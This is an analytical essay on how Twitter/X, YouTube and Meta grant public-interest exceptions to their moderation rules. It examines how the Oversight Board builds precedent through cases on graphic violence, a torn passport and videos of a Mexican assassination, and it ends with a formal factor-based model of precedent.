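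Twitter used the notice on an April 2020 tweet by the Brazilian politician Osmar Terra, who had written that quarantine increases the spread of the coronavirus, according to TribLive. The best-known use came on May 29, 2020, when Donald Trump tweeted about protests in Minneapolis that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Fortune (2020) reported that the notice said the tweet broke the rule against glorifying violence but that keeping it accessible might be in the public's interest. This was the first time Twitter had applied the notice to a head of state, according to *Social media*, an assessment by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Twitter used the notice again in June, when Trump threatened protesters outside the White House with "serious force", according to *Twitter slaps label on another Trump tweet as the platform's scrutiny intensifies* (McMurry, 2020).

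Facebook left the same words up because it decided they broke no rule. Twitter's approach was better for outsiders because its label recorded both a violation and an exception.

Its reasons were less useful. Snopes' *Did Twitter Slap a Warning Label on a Trump Tweet* reproduces Twitter's explanation, which cited the historical context of the last line, its connection to violence and the risk of inspiring similar acts. Twitter kept the tweet up "given its relevance to ongoing matters of public importance", but almost anything a president says about a riot would meet that description. A later decision-maker would need to know why that relevance outweighed the risk of violence here, and when it would not. X's current policy makes the decision even harder to apply. X says that exceptions for glorifying violence are unlikely but possible in very rare cases, for instance if the post has only a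 remote connection to actual violence, yet Twitter had stressed the connection to violence when it labelled Trump's tweet.

In October 2019, Twitter wrote that its actions and policies would "set precedent around online speech". In the same post, it said that this general statement would replace comments on individual tweets. X still says that every decision "sets a new precedent" and that it will build "a case history that makes these calls easier to make". Its policy page contains no such history. X's staff may have one, but a politician whose post they remove can't cite it.

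In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, X began requiring a "high profile" account for the exception instead of 100,000 followers, as Engadget's *X changes its policy around 'newsworthy' posts that would otherwise break rules* (2023) reported. X said it was in the public's interest to understand what was happening in real time. But the exception still covers only politicians, officials and parties, so the change did not help witnesses who filmed an attack. The news agency and the private account could not use it for their videos of the shooting, although a minister who reposted the agency's footage could.

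It is also harder to check whether an account is "high profile" than whether it has 100,000 followers. The current English text omits the consultation with colleagues outside Trust and Safety that the Slovak text describes, and the stated goal of "consistent and transparent application of the notice".

X probably needs the exception less than Twitter did. The Berlin research institute HIIG found that since Elon Musk's takeover, X has dropped its policies on crisis misinformation, COVID-19 and misinformation about election outcomes, so Terra's tweet about quarantine might not need an exception today. X also says it is generally moving away from a simple choice between taking posts down and leaving them up. If X only shows a rule-breaking post to fewer people, the post can stay up without an exception.

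### YouTube's change of threshold

Under YouTube's published exception, a video that would otherwise break the rules may stay up if it has educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. YouTube assesses each case separately and warns creators that adding context does not guarantee an exception. According to YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, the company considers a video's title, its description and the context given in its sound or pictures, and enforces its policies regardless of the speaker's position.

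YouTube's moderators received more specific instructions in training material from December 2024, which told them to leave up a video that was in the public interest if no more than half of it broke the rules. The limit had been a quarter. The New York Times revealed the change in June 2025 in an article that The Star also published, as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos*. The article links the change to Trump's return to the White House, but the new limit applied from December 18, a month before his inauguration.

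The public interest covered discussion of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and much else. Moderators who had doubts about a video were supposed to ask a superior instead of removing it. According to the material, YouTube had also begun to allow clips of candidates before the 2024 election, even if the candidates broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with enforcing the rules regardless of the speaker's position.

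YouTube taught the policy through decisions on real videos. One video falsely claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube kept it up because it covered recent actions by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and cited a study and news headlines showing that the subject was highly debated. The creator had not explicitly advised against vaccination, so YouTube rated the risk of harm as low. A commentator in a South Korean video more than three hours long imagined the former president Yoon Suk Yeol in a guillotine. YouTube allowed it because most of the video discussed Yoon's impeachment and arrest, and because the wish to execute him by guillotine was "not feasible". It also kept up a 43-minute video about cabinet hearings that contained a slur about a transgender person, because there was only one violation.

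These would make better precedents than most of Meta's four examples. A moderator can infer that a video urging viewers to refuse the vaccine would be a different case. A wish to see Yoon shot might be different too, since shooting someone is feasible. But some of the reasons are poor. YouTube considered the vaccine video more newsworthy because it mentioned JD Vance and Elon Musk, and any creator can mention them. All three videos stayed up, as did the posts in Meta's examples, so they do not show a moderator when to refuse an exception. The vaccine video has since disappeared from YouTube for unclear reasons. If YouTube removed it, moderators would need to know whether the company had reversed its decision to allow it.

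Nicole Bell, a YouTube spokesperson, replied that the definition of public interest is always evolving and that the company updates its guidance accordingly. In a fuller statement for Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*, Bell said that the exceptions were long-standing, applied to a small fraction of videos, and kept YouTube from removing, for example, an hours-long news podcast because of one short violent clip. That example supports having an exception, but it is a poor reason to raise the limit, because the old limit of a quarter would already have allowed such a clip. Two minutes of violence make up less than 2 percent of a two-hour podcast.

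In December 2025, YouTube made part of its approach public by adding public interest content to the published exceptions in several policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). By then moderators had been working with the new limit for almost a year.

### What a later decision could cite

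An exception that depends on who is speaking gives little guidance on how to treat other speakers. The main precedent it can set is about who else belongs in the favoured group. Meta already follows a principle of this kind for cross-check. If it lists one ministry in a national government, it aims to list them all. A newspaper could similarly argue that it should be listed because a rival is, but it has no way of finding out whether the rival is on the list.

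YouTube's change allowed a three-hour video to contain as much as 90 minutes of forbidden material, up from 45. Moderators don't need precedents to apply a numerical threshold like this in easy cases, because they only have to measure. But the amount of forbidden material in a video is a poor guide to its harm. If somebody posted the guillotine remark as a separate video, nearly all of that video would break the rules, although the words would be the same. Precedents could still help moderators decide what to count, such as whether the violation in the South Korean video was one sentence or the whole exchange around it.

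Reasons based on content are the most useful for later cases, because the same features appear in posts by other people. X weighs such features, including whether a post is part of a public debate with other officials and whether it has value as a public record, but it makes exceptions only for politicians. If X published those decisions, it could apply their reasoning to posts by journalists and witnesses.

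Meta has resisted even a modest use of its past decisions. The Board proposed that if cross-check reviewers rarely overturned a certain kind of flag, Meta should consider acting on such flags sooner. Meta replied that its decisions would be "not influenced by previous decisions or generalizations". It was right to worry about presuming that posts broke the rules because of, say, the language they were in. But its wording would also exclude a past decision that came with reasons, even though a reviewer could examine those reasons and decline to follow the decision if the new case differed. Meta also said that it had kept context-specific decisions to a small group because quality and consistency suffered when more reviewers made them. Courts, which also have many judges, use precedent partly to deal with that problem.

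### The case for secrecy

Meta's main argument for keeping its detailed criteria secret is that people would manipulate the system if they knew them. This can be a serious problem, as with YouTube's threshold, where a creator who knew the limit could add harmless footage until the forbidden part made up less than half of the video. But it is much harder to fake being a government minister, so Twitter could publish who qualified for its notice without much risk. It would even be good if people adapted to some criteria. If creators learn that YouTube is stricter about videos that tell people to refuse vaccines, some will leave out the advice that worried YouTube.

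Meta also argued that publicly marking listed accounts would make them targets. This is a good reason to protect a dissident, but the Board had asked for compulsory marks only on certain groups, such as state actors, political candidates, business partners and the media. A finance ministry is unlikely to become a target because people know it gets extra review. The media are a harder case, since marking a reporter in a conflict zone could attract the false reports that cross-check is meant to guard against. Meta could instead tell the reporter privately that the account is listed. Meta's replies to the Board concern the safety of listed accounts. Companies may also worry about the safety of their moderators, but they can publish a reason without naming the person who wrote it.

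The need for speed is a better argument against long deliberation than against publishing reasons. Meta resisted having a second employee approve each addition to its lists because this would take staff away from urgent cases. It may have to decide about the shooting video within minutes, and nobody would expect a full written judgment by then. But it could publish its reasons a week later, and many cross-check decisions took longer than that.

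These arguments are much weaker when an auditor sees the records in confidence. Meta cited users' privacy when it withheld its list from the Board, although the Board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed more. Companies may also need such records themselves. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly considering suing YouTube for removing users' videos (MediaPost, *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation*, 2026). A file of reasoned decisions, including refusals, would help YouTube show that it had treated similar videos alike. YouTube could give that file to a regulator without telling creators how much forbidden material they can get away with.

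## How the Oversight Board uses its own past decisions

Meta, X and YouTube make most of their exceptions without explaining them. The Oversight Board publishes full written reasons for its main rulings on posts on Meta's platforms, including the arguments of members who disagreed, and its charter requires it to take earlier rulings into account. Its rulings are therefore where past decisions are most likely to guide later exceptions on Facebook and Instagram.

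### How a case reaches the Board

Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot withdraw money it has already committed. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for deciding a case in a way Meta dislikes.

A user who disagrees with Meta about a post must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then has 15 days to apply to the Board. Either the person who published the post or someone who reported it can apply. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult, as it did with the video from Sudan. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) list importance and "precedential impact" among the criteria it might use. The committee has to be very selective, because users sent the Board nearly two million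 appeals in its first two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Oversight Board plans to introduce Warning Screens on Facebook Posts* (2022).

A panel of five Board members decides a standard case, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The Board's staff normally assign the members at random and do not publish their names. Similar cases will therefore probably go to different members, and precedent ought to help them decide consistently. The full Board also sees each draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

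The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the Board aims to decide it within another 90, so it might not rule on the news agency's video until six months after the shooting. In urgent cases, the Board can use an expedited procedure that takes at most 30 days. It can also issue a summary decision, which is a shorter ruling, when Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed its original decision.

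Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling that a post must stay up, come down or go behind a warning screen, unless doing so could break the law. For recommendations and policy advisory opinions, in which the Board gives general advice on a policy, Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days.

### The precedent clause

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), earlier decisions have "precedential value and should be viewed as highly persuasive" if the facts, policies or other factors are similar enough. Legally, this makes them persuasive rather than binding, though "highly" implies that a panel needs a good reason to depart from one. The charter does not define similarity. It also has no procedure for overruling decisions, so a panel that thinks an earlier ruling was wrong can decline to follow it without anyone declaring whether it still applies.

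The clause governs the Board's decisions, not Meta's. Under the bylaws, Meta "will be informed by" rulings when it refines its policies in similar contexts, which is a much weaker commitment. If a post closely resembles one that the Board restored, neither document requires Meta's reviewers to treat it the same way.

People argue from precedent in the Board's proceedings. In the Sudan case, Meta cited four earlier rulings to show that political speech was central to "Voice", its name for the value of free expression. The bylaws suggest that users read previous decisions before writing their statements, so a user can argue that an earlier exception covers the new post. The Board warns that the summary at the top of a ruling has no precedential value, so anyone relying on the ruling has to use the full text.

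### Sudan, Bucha and Owo

Three rulings from 2022 show the Board building a line of precedent on graphic violence.

The first concerned a video from Sudan that Meta removed and later restored under its newsworthiness allowance. According to the Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video*, a user posted it the day after the coup. It showed a person with a serious head wound and a detached eye lying beside a car. The caption urged people to stand together and not to trust the military, and its hashtags referred to documenting military abuses. When Meta removed the post, it also barred the user from creating new content for 30 days. Meta granted the allowance three days after the video was posted, but a miscommunication among its staff delayed the video's return by nearly five weeks.

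The Board agreed that the video should be up, behind a warning screen that kept out minors. It also found that the first removal had followed the rules. At the start of its policy on graphic content, Meta promised to allow such material when people shared it to raise awareness, but the specific rules that followed banned every video of dismemberment outside a medical setting. The rules did not include the exception that users might have expected, so Meta could restore the post only by granting an allowance.

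The Board thought allowances were a bad way to protect evidence of atrocities. Meta had documented 17 allowances under the graphic content policy in the year to March 2022, and had removed 90.7 million pieces of content under the same policy in the first nine months of 2021, or more than five million for each allowance. The Board recommended a written exception for videos that document human rights abuses or raise awareness of them.

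The second case involved a much milder image. In April 2022, a user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body lying face down in a street in Bucha, Ukraine. According to the Board, the user called it the "most innocuous" of the pictures from Bucha. The accompanying text compared the Russian army to the Nazis and quoted a wartime poem that called for killing fascists. Meta removed the post as hate speech, then restored it after the Board took the case. Twenty-four days later, Meta put a warning screen over the photograph because it showed a violent death. In November, the Board rejected both the original removal and Meta's finding that the photograph broke the graphic content policy.

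The third case, decided a month later, fell between the other two. On June 5, 2022, gunmen attacked a Catholic church in Owo, Nigeria, and killed at least 40 people. An Instagram user posted a video of bloodied bodies on the church floor, some with their faces visible. Meta's software first left it up behind a warning screen. The user then added a caption calling the attack sad and a long string of hashtags, mostly about airsoft, a game played with imitation guns. Soon afterwards Meta's system removed the post because it matched a nearly identical video that staff had wrongly added to a matching bank. Meta later admitted that the banked video broke no rule, but it still wanted the user's post removed because of the hashtags, which it read as sadistic.

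In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022), the Oversight Board first considered the footage without the hashtags and compared it with the two earlier cases.

| | Bucha photograph | Owo video | Sudan video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible injuries | None | Bloodied bodies, but no dismemberment or innards | Head wound and detached eye |
| Person identifiable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowance needed | No | No | Yes |
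| Warning screen | No | Yes | Yes |

The Board found that the Owo video needed a warning screen because it was significantly more graphic than the Bucha photograph, but did not need an allowance because it was significantly less graphic than the Sudan video. The Board added that if the footage had shown dismemberment or innards, Meta would have had to remove it or grant an allowance. The Board distinguished the earlier cases as a court would, leaving both results in place and stating which extra fact would have changed the outcome.

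The Owo and Sudan videos would carry the same warning screen, but Meta reaches that result in different ways. Software or an ordinary reviewer can put a screen over footage like the Owo video, while the Sudan video had to reach specialist staff who could grant an allowance. If a witness to a war posts footage of a dismembered body rather than a bloody one, an ordinary reviewer therefore cannot keep it up.

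The comparison doesn't settle how a moderator should treat a recognisable body with no visible injuries, because the Bucha photograph showed neither a face nor a wound and the Owo video showed both. The Board's main reasons for the warning screen in the Owo case were the visible faces and the known location, which raised concerns about the privacy of the victims and their families. A recognisable face would therefore probably be enough to justify a screen, but a moderator who remembered only that the Board had ranked three posts by how graphic they were would miss this.

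The Board also described its own precedent slightly inconsistently. In the Sudan ruling, it said the video showed a head wound and a detached eye, which it classed as dismemberment. In the Nigerian ruling, it said the same video showed dismemberment and visible innards. The difference did not affect the outcome of the Nigerian case, but it might affect a later case about a wound like the one in Sudan. A case library should therefore keep the original facts next to each later summary.

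The Board's members disagreed about the hashtags. The majority thought the user was trying to reach the account's usual readers, and noted that Meta had found no sign that anyone used these hashtags as coded mockery. The majority relied on an earlier ruling, about a quotation attributed to a Nazi, in which the Board had treated friends' comments as evidence of what a post meant. Here the comments included prayers for the victims. The majority also cited a ruling on news about the Taliban, in which the Board had held that people need not expressly condemn terrorists when discussing them.

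The minority thought that gun hashtags next to identifiable shooting victims would look sadistic to survivors, whatever the user intended. It also pointed out that a moderator could not have known that this user put similar hashtags on most posts. Both sides distinguished the Sudan case, where the hashtags were clearly about documenting abuse. The minority saw the lack of such clear hashtags as a reason to remove the Nigerian post, while the majority held that hashtags do not have to comment on the video at all. No member disputed the warning screen, which followed from the precedents, but the precedents did not resolve the disagreement over what the hashtags meant.

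These rulings affected the Board's reasoning more than Meta's rules. In response to the Sudan recommendation, Meta said that a general exception would be difficult to apply at its scale, and agreed only to study one. It also repeated that the removal had been an error and said the video "did not violate our policies", although the Board had just found that it did. Meta told the Board that it had granted no allowances for footage of the church attack, even though other videos of the attack did show innards.

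The Sudan ruling may have had more influence later. In another case about a video of a killing, Meta concluded that even if the victim's internal organs had been visible, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because its text condemned the violence or raised awareness of it. The Oversight Board agreed and cited the Sudan ruling in its explanation.

### Prisoners of war and a torn passport

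In 2023, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to allow a video of Armenian prisoners of war. The rule at issue protects prisoners' identities, so the Board could not decide the case on how graphic the footage was. It asked Meta to give its staff better internal guidance on such videos, and to develop a protocol for preserving evidence of human rights violations and sharing it with the authorities.

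The Board had been asking for something like that protocol since its 2021 ruling on Trump. It complained in the Sudan ruling that Meta had reported no progress, and raised the matter again in the Armenian case. Meta has since reported that it implemented the recommendation. Meta was not obliged to do so, but the Board could use each ruling to repeat its request in public, a form of influence that resembles lobbying more than precedent.

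The Oversight Board's 2026 ruling *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* is more useful for seeing how the Board handles a precedent that favors the opposite outcome. The case concerned a post by a leading German news agency that showed the passport of a dual German and Russian citizen whom Russia had convicted of treason and later released in a prisoner swap. At a press event in August 2025, he tried to burn the passport, then tore it up and threw it on the ground, where the page with his personal data landed face up.

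Meta bans posts that show passport numbers, even the poster's own. Several reviewers found that the agency's photograph broke this rule, but the post got further review under cross-check, and specialists then granted an allowance. Meta reasoned that the man had destroyed the passport in front of the press as a political statement, that the agency had described the event properly, and that he had not reported the post.

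In its policy advisory opinion on private residential information, the Board had urged Meta to protect privacy by default and not to presume that people consent when others post their details. The minority followed that opinion, arguing that a man who had first tried to burn the page could hardly have meant to publish it, and that criminals could use the data even if the Russian state already had it. The majority held that the "unique facts" of the case overcame the presumption in favor of privacy, because he had invited the press and must have known what their photographs would show. It also drew on the opinion's passage about journalists' role in informing the public.

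The majority called the facts unique, which makes this a narrow precedent. The Board could easily decide differently if a passer-by photographed a dissident tearing up an identity card in the street. Yet the majority also used the case to recommend a written exception for adults who reveal their own data as political speech. That exception would apply only to people who post their own data, so it would not have covered the agency's post, and the agency would need a new allowance next time. The Board again asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors in its balancing test.

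In both the Sudan and passport rulings, the Board treated a justified allowance as a sign that the rule needed a new exception. This is close to Schauer's view, and it makes sense for a body that can hear so few cases. A written exception can protect thousands of posts that will never reach the Board, though Meta decides whether to write one.

### Applying a ruling to other posts

Meta has one duty beyond the post in the case. It must check whether "identical content with parallel context" remains on its platforms and, if it has the technical and operational capacity, act on that content too. Meta itself decides whether the content is identical, the context is parallel and it has the capacity to act.

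The duty is narrow even if Meta performs it well. If the Board restored the agency's video of the shooting, the ruling could extend to copies with similar captions. It would not cover the private account's video from another angle, because the footage is not identical. The user who posted that video would have to rely on Meta being "informed" by the ruling, or start a new appeal.

The requirement about context is reasonable, as the church attack shows. Meta judged nearly identical footage unacceptable only when it carried the hashtags. Its matching software could easily have found the copies, but somebody still had to read the captions. In that case the Board told Meta to restore everything it had removed because the video was wrongly added to its matching bank, and to cancel the resulting penalties. The Board had already dealt with wrongly banked content in its ruling on a Colombian police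 cartoon.

The best measure of whether the Board's decisions work as precedents would be how often Meta applies a ruling to other matching posts, but neither the charter nor the bylaws require Meta to publish that figure. Meta must state publicly how it has carried out each ruling, and the Board's annual report must cover how promptly it did so. But Meta could meet every deadline without applying any ruling to a second post. A more useful report would give the number of matching posts Meta found after each ruling, how many it restored or removed, and why it took no action on the rest.

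The Board has measured some wider effects, but these followed policy changes. After Meta accepted the Board's argument that an Iranian protest slogan meant "down with Khamenei" rather than a threat to kill him, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29 percent across the same accounts, pages and groups. After Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr"), daily posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. These increases suggest that Meta was removing less, although the news can also change how often people use such words.

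### What the precedents cover

A user can cite a precedent only if the Board has decided a similar case. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, collected 147 decisions from the Board's website, covering 2020 to 2025, and classified them by place, language, policy and outcome. The collection is incomplete because the Board had published more than 200 decisions by then.

The decisions refer to 65 countries, but 41 of those appear only once or twice. The United States appears 31 times, more than any other country. Chala classed 80 cases as coming from the Global South, 45 from the Global North and 22 from both, so the Board has not simply concentrated on rich countries. Having so few decisions about most countries matters more for interpreting a slogan or a slur, whose meaning may not carry over from one country to another, than for deciding whether innards are visible.

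Language is harder to assess because 75 of the decisions do not state the language of the post. Among the rest, 18 concerned posts in English, 11 in Arabic and 9 in Spanish, and 17 involved more than one language. Chala estimates that about 71 percent of all the cases involved languages other than English, but the figure could be from 37 to 88 percent depending on how one classifies the unlabelled cases.

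The imbalance between policies is greater. Three policies (hate speech, dangerous individuals and organisations, and violence and incitement) account for roughly 70 percent of the decisions that name a policy. Chala's breakdown lists only five decisions under violent and graphic content, so the scale the Board worked out from Sudan, Bucha and Owo rests on very few cases, even though it is one of the Board's clearest examples of reasoning from precedent.

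Many of the 147 decisions are also weak precedents. Sixty-one are summary decisions, and in 60 of those Meta had reversed itself. Summary decisions can show that Meta agreed it had made a mistake, but they seldom settle a question on which reasonable people disagreed. The other 86 cases received a full review.

Chala found that, after a full review, the Board overturned Meta in 64 percent of English-language cases and 73 percent of others, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 72 such cases to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Similar rates also wouldn't prove consistency, since the Board could overturn Meta equally often in two languages while treating matching posts differently. Testing for consistency would require pairs of cases alike in the relevant respects, which are rare because the Board tries to choose cases that raise new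 questions.

### The critics and the Board's reply

The simplest criticism is that the Board decides too few cases. In five years it has issued a few hundred decisions, a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. Common law courts also decide a small share of disputes, but one judgment can settle thousands of cases in the courts below. The Board's rulings do not bind Meta's reviewers in the same way. Wong and Floridi made this objection in a 2023 assessment of the Board. According to Chala's summary of it, Meta has discretion over whether a ruling sets a precedent beyond the specific case.

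One remedy would be for Meta to apply each ruling to all substantially similar posts unless it published a reason not to. This would use the charter's own test of similarity and still let Meta distinguish new posts.

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024) takes the criticism further. She argues that the Board's decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one", since they have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. In her view, resembling a court has helped the Board win respect from journalists and academics without making it do the hardest part of a court's work. It has adopted international human rights law as its standard but applied it shallowly, which makes its decisions hard to predict, and it has often avoided a definite answer in the most difficult cases. Douek does credit the Board with real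 independence from Meta and with reforms that activists had sought for years.

Her point about prediction is the most serious one for precedent, because a ruling without a clear reason gives the next panel little to follow. It applies to some rulings more than others. In the passport case, the majority relied on "the totality of circumstances", so it would be hard to say which of them a future protester could do without. The ruling on the church attack is much easier to use because it identifies the features that call for a warning screen and those that would call for an allowance. Even there, the Board does not explain how much public interest it takes to outweigh a family's privacy.

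Helfer and Land (2023) argue in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* that sceptics should compare the Board to an international human rights tribunal, which faces the same challenges, rather than to a domestic court. Such tribunals also depend on the governments they judge to carry out their rulings, and people still cite their judgments. The comparison makes the Board's lack of coercive power look less unusual, but it does not help a user whose post resembles one the Board has already restored, because Meta can still leave that user's post down.

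In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025), the Oversight Board claims to have a growing body of "reasoned, principled jurisprudence" and argues that the tests in human rights law keep its reasoning consistent over time. It reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Among other changes, users can now explain the context of a post when they appeal, and Meta tells people which policy they allegedly broke. The Board concedes that it relies on Meta's cooperation, that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and that no other platform has set up anything similar.

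These results are substantial, and they make it hard to argue that the Board has no real effect. But they come from its recommendations, so they provide little evidence about whether its rulings guide decisions on similar posts. Douek also objects that the Board counts implemented recommendations without tracking whether they improve people's lives. The figures on the Iranian slogan and "shaheed" partly answer this objection, but only for two changes.

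A percentage also gives equal weight to every recommendation. After the Sudan ruling, Meta promised to describe on its newsworthiness page the actions it might take, such as adding a warning screen, and said it would then consider that recommendation complete. When Meta last updated its page on the case, in June 2023, it was still studying the written exception. The edit to the newsworthiness page would count as much as a written exception that might have protected thousands of videos.

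## Four videos of one assassination: a test of treating like cases alike

The rulings on Sudan, Bucha and Owo compared footage of three different events, so one could always point to differences between them. In December 2024 the Oversight Board decided a set of cases with far fewer differences. Four accounts had posted similar videos of the same killing on the same day, and Meta had left two up and removed the other two.

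### The posts

On May 29, 2024, the last day of campaigning before Mexico's national elections, an attacker shot and killed José Alfredo Cabrera Barrientos at a rally. He was running for mayor of Coyuca de Benítez, in the state of Guerrero. The videos show him shaking hands with the crowd. Somebody aims a gun at him, and then there are blurred images, gunshots and screams. The details of the posts come from the Oversight Board's *Candidate for Mayor Assassinated in Mexico* (2024).

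| Post | Content besides the footage | Views | Meta's decision | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor post | 23 candidates murdered in this election cycle; statement from the state prosecutor's office | About 59,000 | Kept under an allowance | Upheld |
| Governor post | Warning that the video is sensitive; the governor's condemnation and condolences | More than 1 million | Kept under an allowance | Upheld |
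| Telegram post | Information about the killing; message that an "uncensored" video is on Telegram | About 17,000 | Removed | Upheld by a majority |
| Casualty post | One attacker shot at the scene, three other people injured; the governor's statement; remark that the video had gone viral | About 11,000 | Removed | Overturned |

All four posts broke the same rule. Under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, Meta had designated the killing a "violating violent event", a category that includes terrorist attacks. Once Meta designates an attack, users may not post footage that shows the moment of the attack on a visible victim, even if a bystander filmed it. Under Meta's internal guidelines, reviewers must remove such footage "regardless of sharing context", even when a post reports or condemns the attack. Meta defends this strictness on the grounds that the footage might inspire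 copycats or serve as propaganda, and that the victims and their families never agreed to the attention.

Meta had put another version of the video in a matching bank, which caught all four posts. The prosecutor and governor posts, both from large media organisations, went to specialists who could grant an allowance. Meta removed the other two automatically but did not penalise the accounts, because it realised that people might be sharing the video to condemn the murder. The Board mentioned that cross-check can lead to this kind of escalation, but did not say whether the two media organisations were on the cross-check lists.

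Meta told the Board it had granted the two allowances because the outlets had "wide national reach" and their captions set the killing in the context of violence during the election. It also said the outlets had taken some editorial care, since the prosecutor post left out the exact moment of the shooting and the governor post carried its own warning. Meta saw some risk of copycat attacks on other candidates and of harm to the family's dignity, but thought the public interest outweighed it.

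These allowances covered only the two posts and anyone who reshared them, and Meta granted no others for footage of this killing. They therefore protected a private user who reshared the governor post but not a news outlet that uploaded its own version.

When the Board took up the cases, Meta looked again at the two removed posts and refused an allowance for either. It said neither came from a "well-known" outlet or gave as much context as the posts it had kept up. It also thought both sensationalised the footage, the Telegram post by directing viewers to uncensored images and the casualty post by stressing that the video had gone viral. Yet Meta kept up the governor post, which had more than ninety times as many views as the casualty post.

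### What the Board decided

The Oversight Board found "no material difference" between the casualty post and the two that Meta had kept. All three came from news outlets reporting on a political killing days before an election. The remark about the video going viral showed how much the event mattered to the public, and the post also reported facts about the casualties and the official response. Cabrera was identifiable, which would normally raise privacy concerns, but he was a public figure at a public rally and the footage did not degrade him. The Board also considered a factor Meta had not cited, the danger to Mexican journalists who report on corruption and organised crime. Many of them censor themselves, so it matters more that the reports they do publish stay available. Six months after the election, the Board ordered Meta to restore the casualty post behind a warning screen.

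A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the Telegram post should be removed. The user had reshared another account's post without adding anything, and the majority saw no sign that the user wanted to inform people or condemn the murder. It concluded that the post was meant to get around the ban by sending viewers to a channel that also featured beheadings. The minority thought the post was similar enough to the others to deserve an allowance too. It objected to relying on the link, because linking to something is not the same as publishing it.

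The decision describes this post in two slightly different ways. According to the Board's statement of the facts, the caption gave information about the assassination, but the majority wrote that the post had no information or caption that suggested an intent to report. These descriptions can both be true if the caption gave a few facts that didn't reveal a purpose, but anyone comparing a new post with this one will need to know how much context this one had.

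The Board also criticised the allowance itself. Meta's public description suggests that reviewers escalate posts that may qualify, but the Board found that Meta neither instructs nor empowers its ordinary reviewers to do this. A news outlet that is not on the cross-check lists and has no contacts at Meta will struggle to reach anyone who can grant an allowance. Even if it does, those staff have to weigh so many factors that the result is hard to predict. The Board concluded that Meta rarely uses the allowance and risks applying it at random.

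Poor escalation explains why the bank removed the casualty post, but not why the post stayed down, because specialists who could grant an allowance eventually reviewed it and still refused.

### The reason model

"No material difference" is a judgement, and Meta had judged otherwise. Researchers in AI and law have tried to define more exactly when an earlier decision settles a later case. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) examines how past decisions can constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom to respond to new circumstances. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) develops a precise answer, known as the reason model. In this model, a court weighs the reasons for one outcome against the reasons for the other, and later decisions must be consistent with that weighing.

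The model treats a case as a set of factors, each of which always favours the same side. For moderation, let *K* be the set of all factors that favour keeping a post and *R* the set of all factors that favour removing it. A decided case then has three parts, here in the notation of *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022):

- *s* is the set of factors present in the post.
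- *x* is the outcome, either keep or remove.
- *X* is the reason for the outcome. It consists of factors in *s* that favour *x* and that the decision-maker considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side.

If the outcome was to keep the post, the decision ranks *X* above *s* ∩ *R*, the set of the post's removal factors. *X* therefore also outranks any smaller set of those factors, and adding factors from *K* to *X* can only strengthen it.

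Now suppose a new post has the set of factors *t*. It must stay up if two conditions hold:

*X* ⊆ *t* and *t* ∩ *R* ⊆ *s* ∩ *R*

In words, the new post has every factor in the old reason, *X*, and no removal factor that the old post lacked. The new post must therefore stay up. Suppose a moderator removed it for a reason *Y*. The old post also had every factor in *Y*, because it had all of the new post's removal factors. Removing the new post would rank *Y* above all its keeping factors, including *X*, but the old decision ranked *X* above all the old post's removal factors, including *Y*, so the two decisions would contradict each other.

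In a weaker version, called the result model, the new post must have all the factors that favored keeping the old one, not just those in the reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning, since the precedent applies only if the new case is at least as strong. Under the reason model, a precedent can apply to more cases, provided the decision-maker has said which factors were enough. Each precedent then works much like a rule ("if *X*, keep the post") that stronger reasons for removing a new post can override.

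### The four posts as sets of factors

The main features Meta and the Board discussed can be written as seven factors, with the Telegram post described as the majority saw it.

| Factor | Prosecutor | Governor | Telegram | Casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k1*: killing of a public figure during an election campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *k2*: context that shows an aim to report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
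| *k3*: outlet with wide national reach | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *r1*: shows the attack on an identifiable victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *r2*: risk of copycats just before the election | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *r3*: directs viewers to uncensored footage | No | No | Yes | No |
| *r4*: says the video went viral | No | No | No | Yes |

The precedent here is the governor post, which has factors {*k1*, *k2*, *k3*, *r1*, *r2*} and which Meta kept. If the reason for keeping it was {*k1*, *k2*}, a political killing reported with context, then that reason also applies to the casualty post. Both posts also have *r1* and *r2*, but Meta decided in the governor post that the reason outweighed them. The casualty post adds only *r4*, saying that a video went viral. It must therefore stay up unless *r4* counts as a factor for removal. If it does, Meta may remove the post but does not have to.

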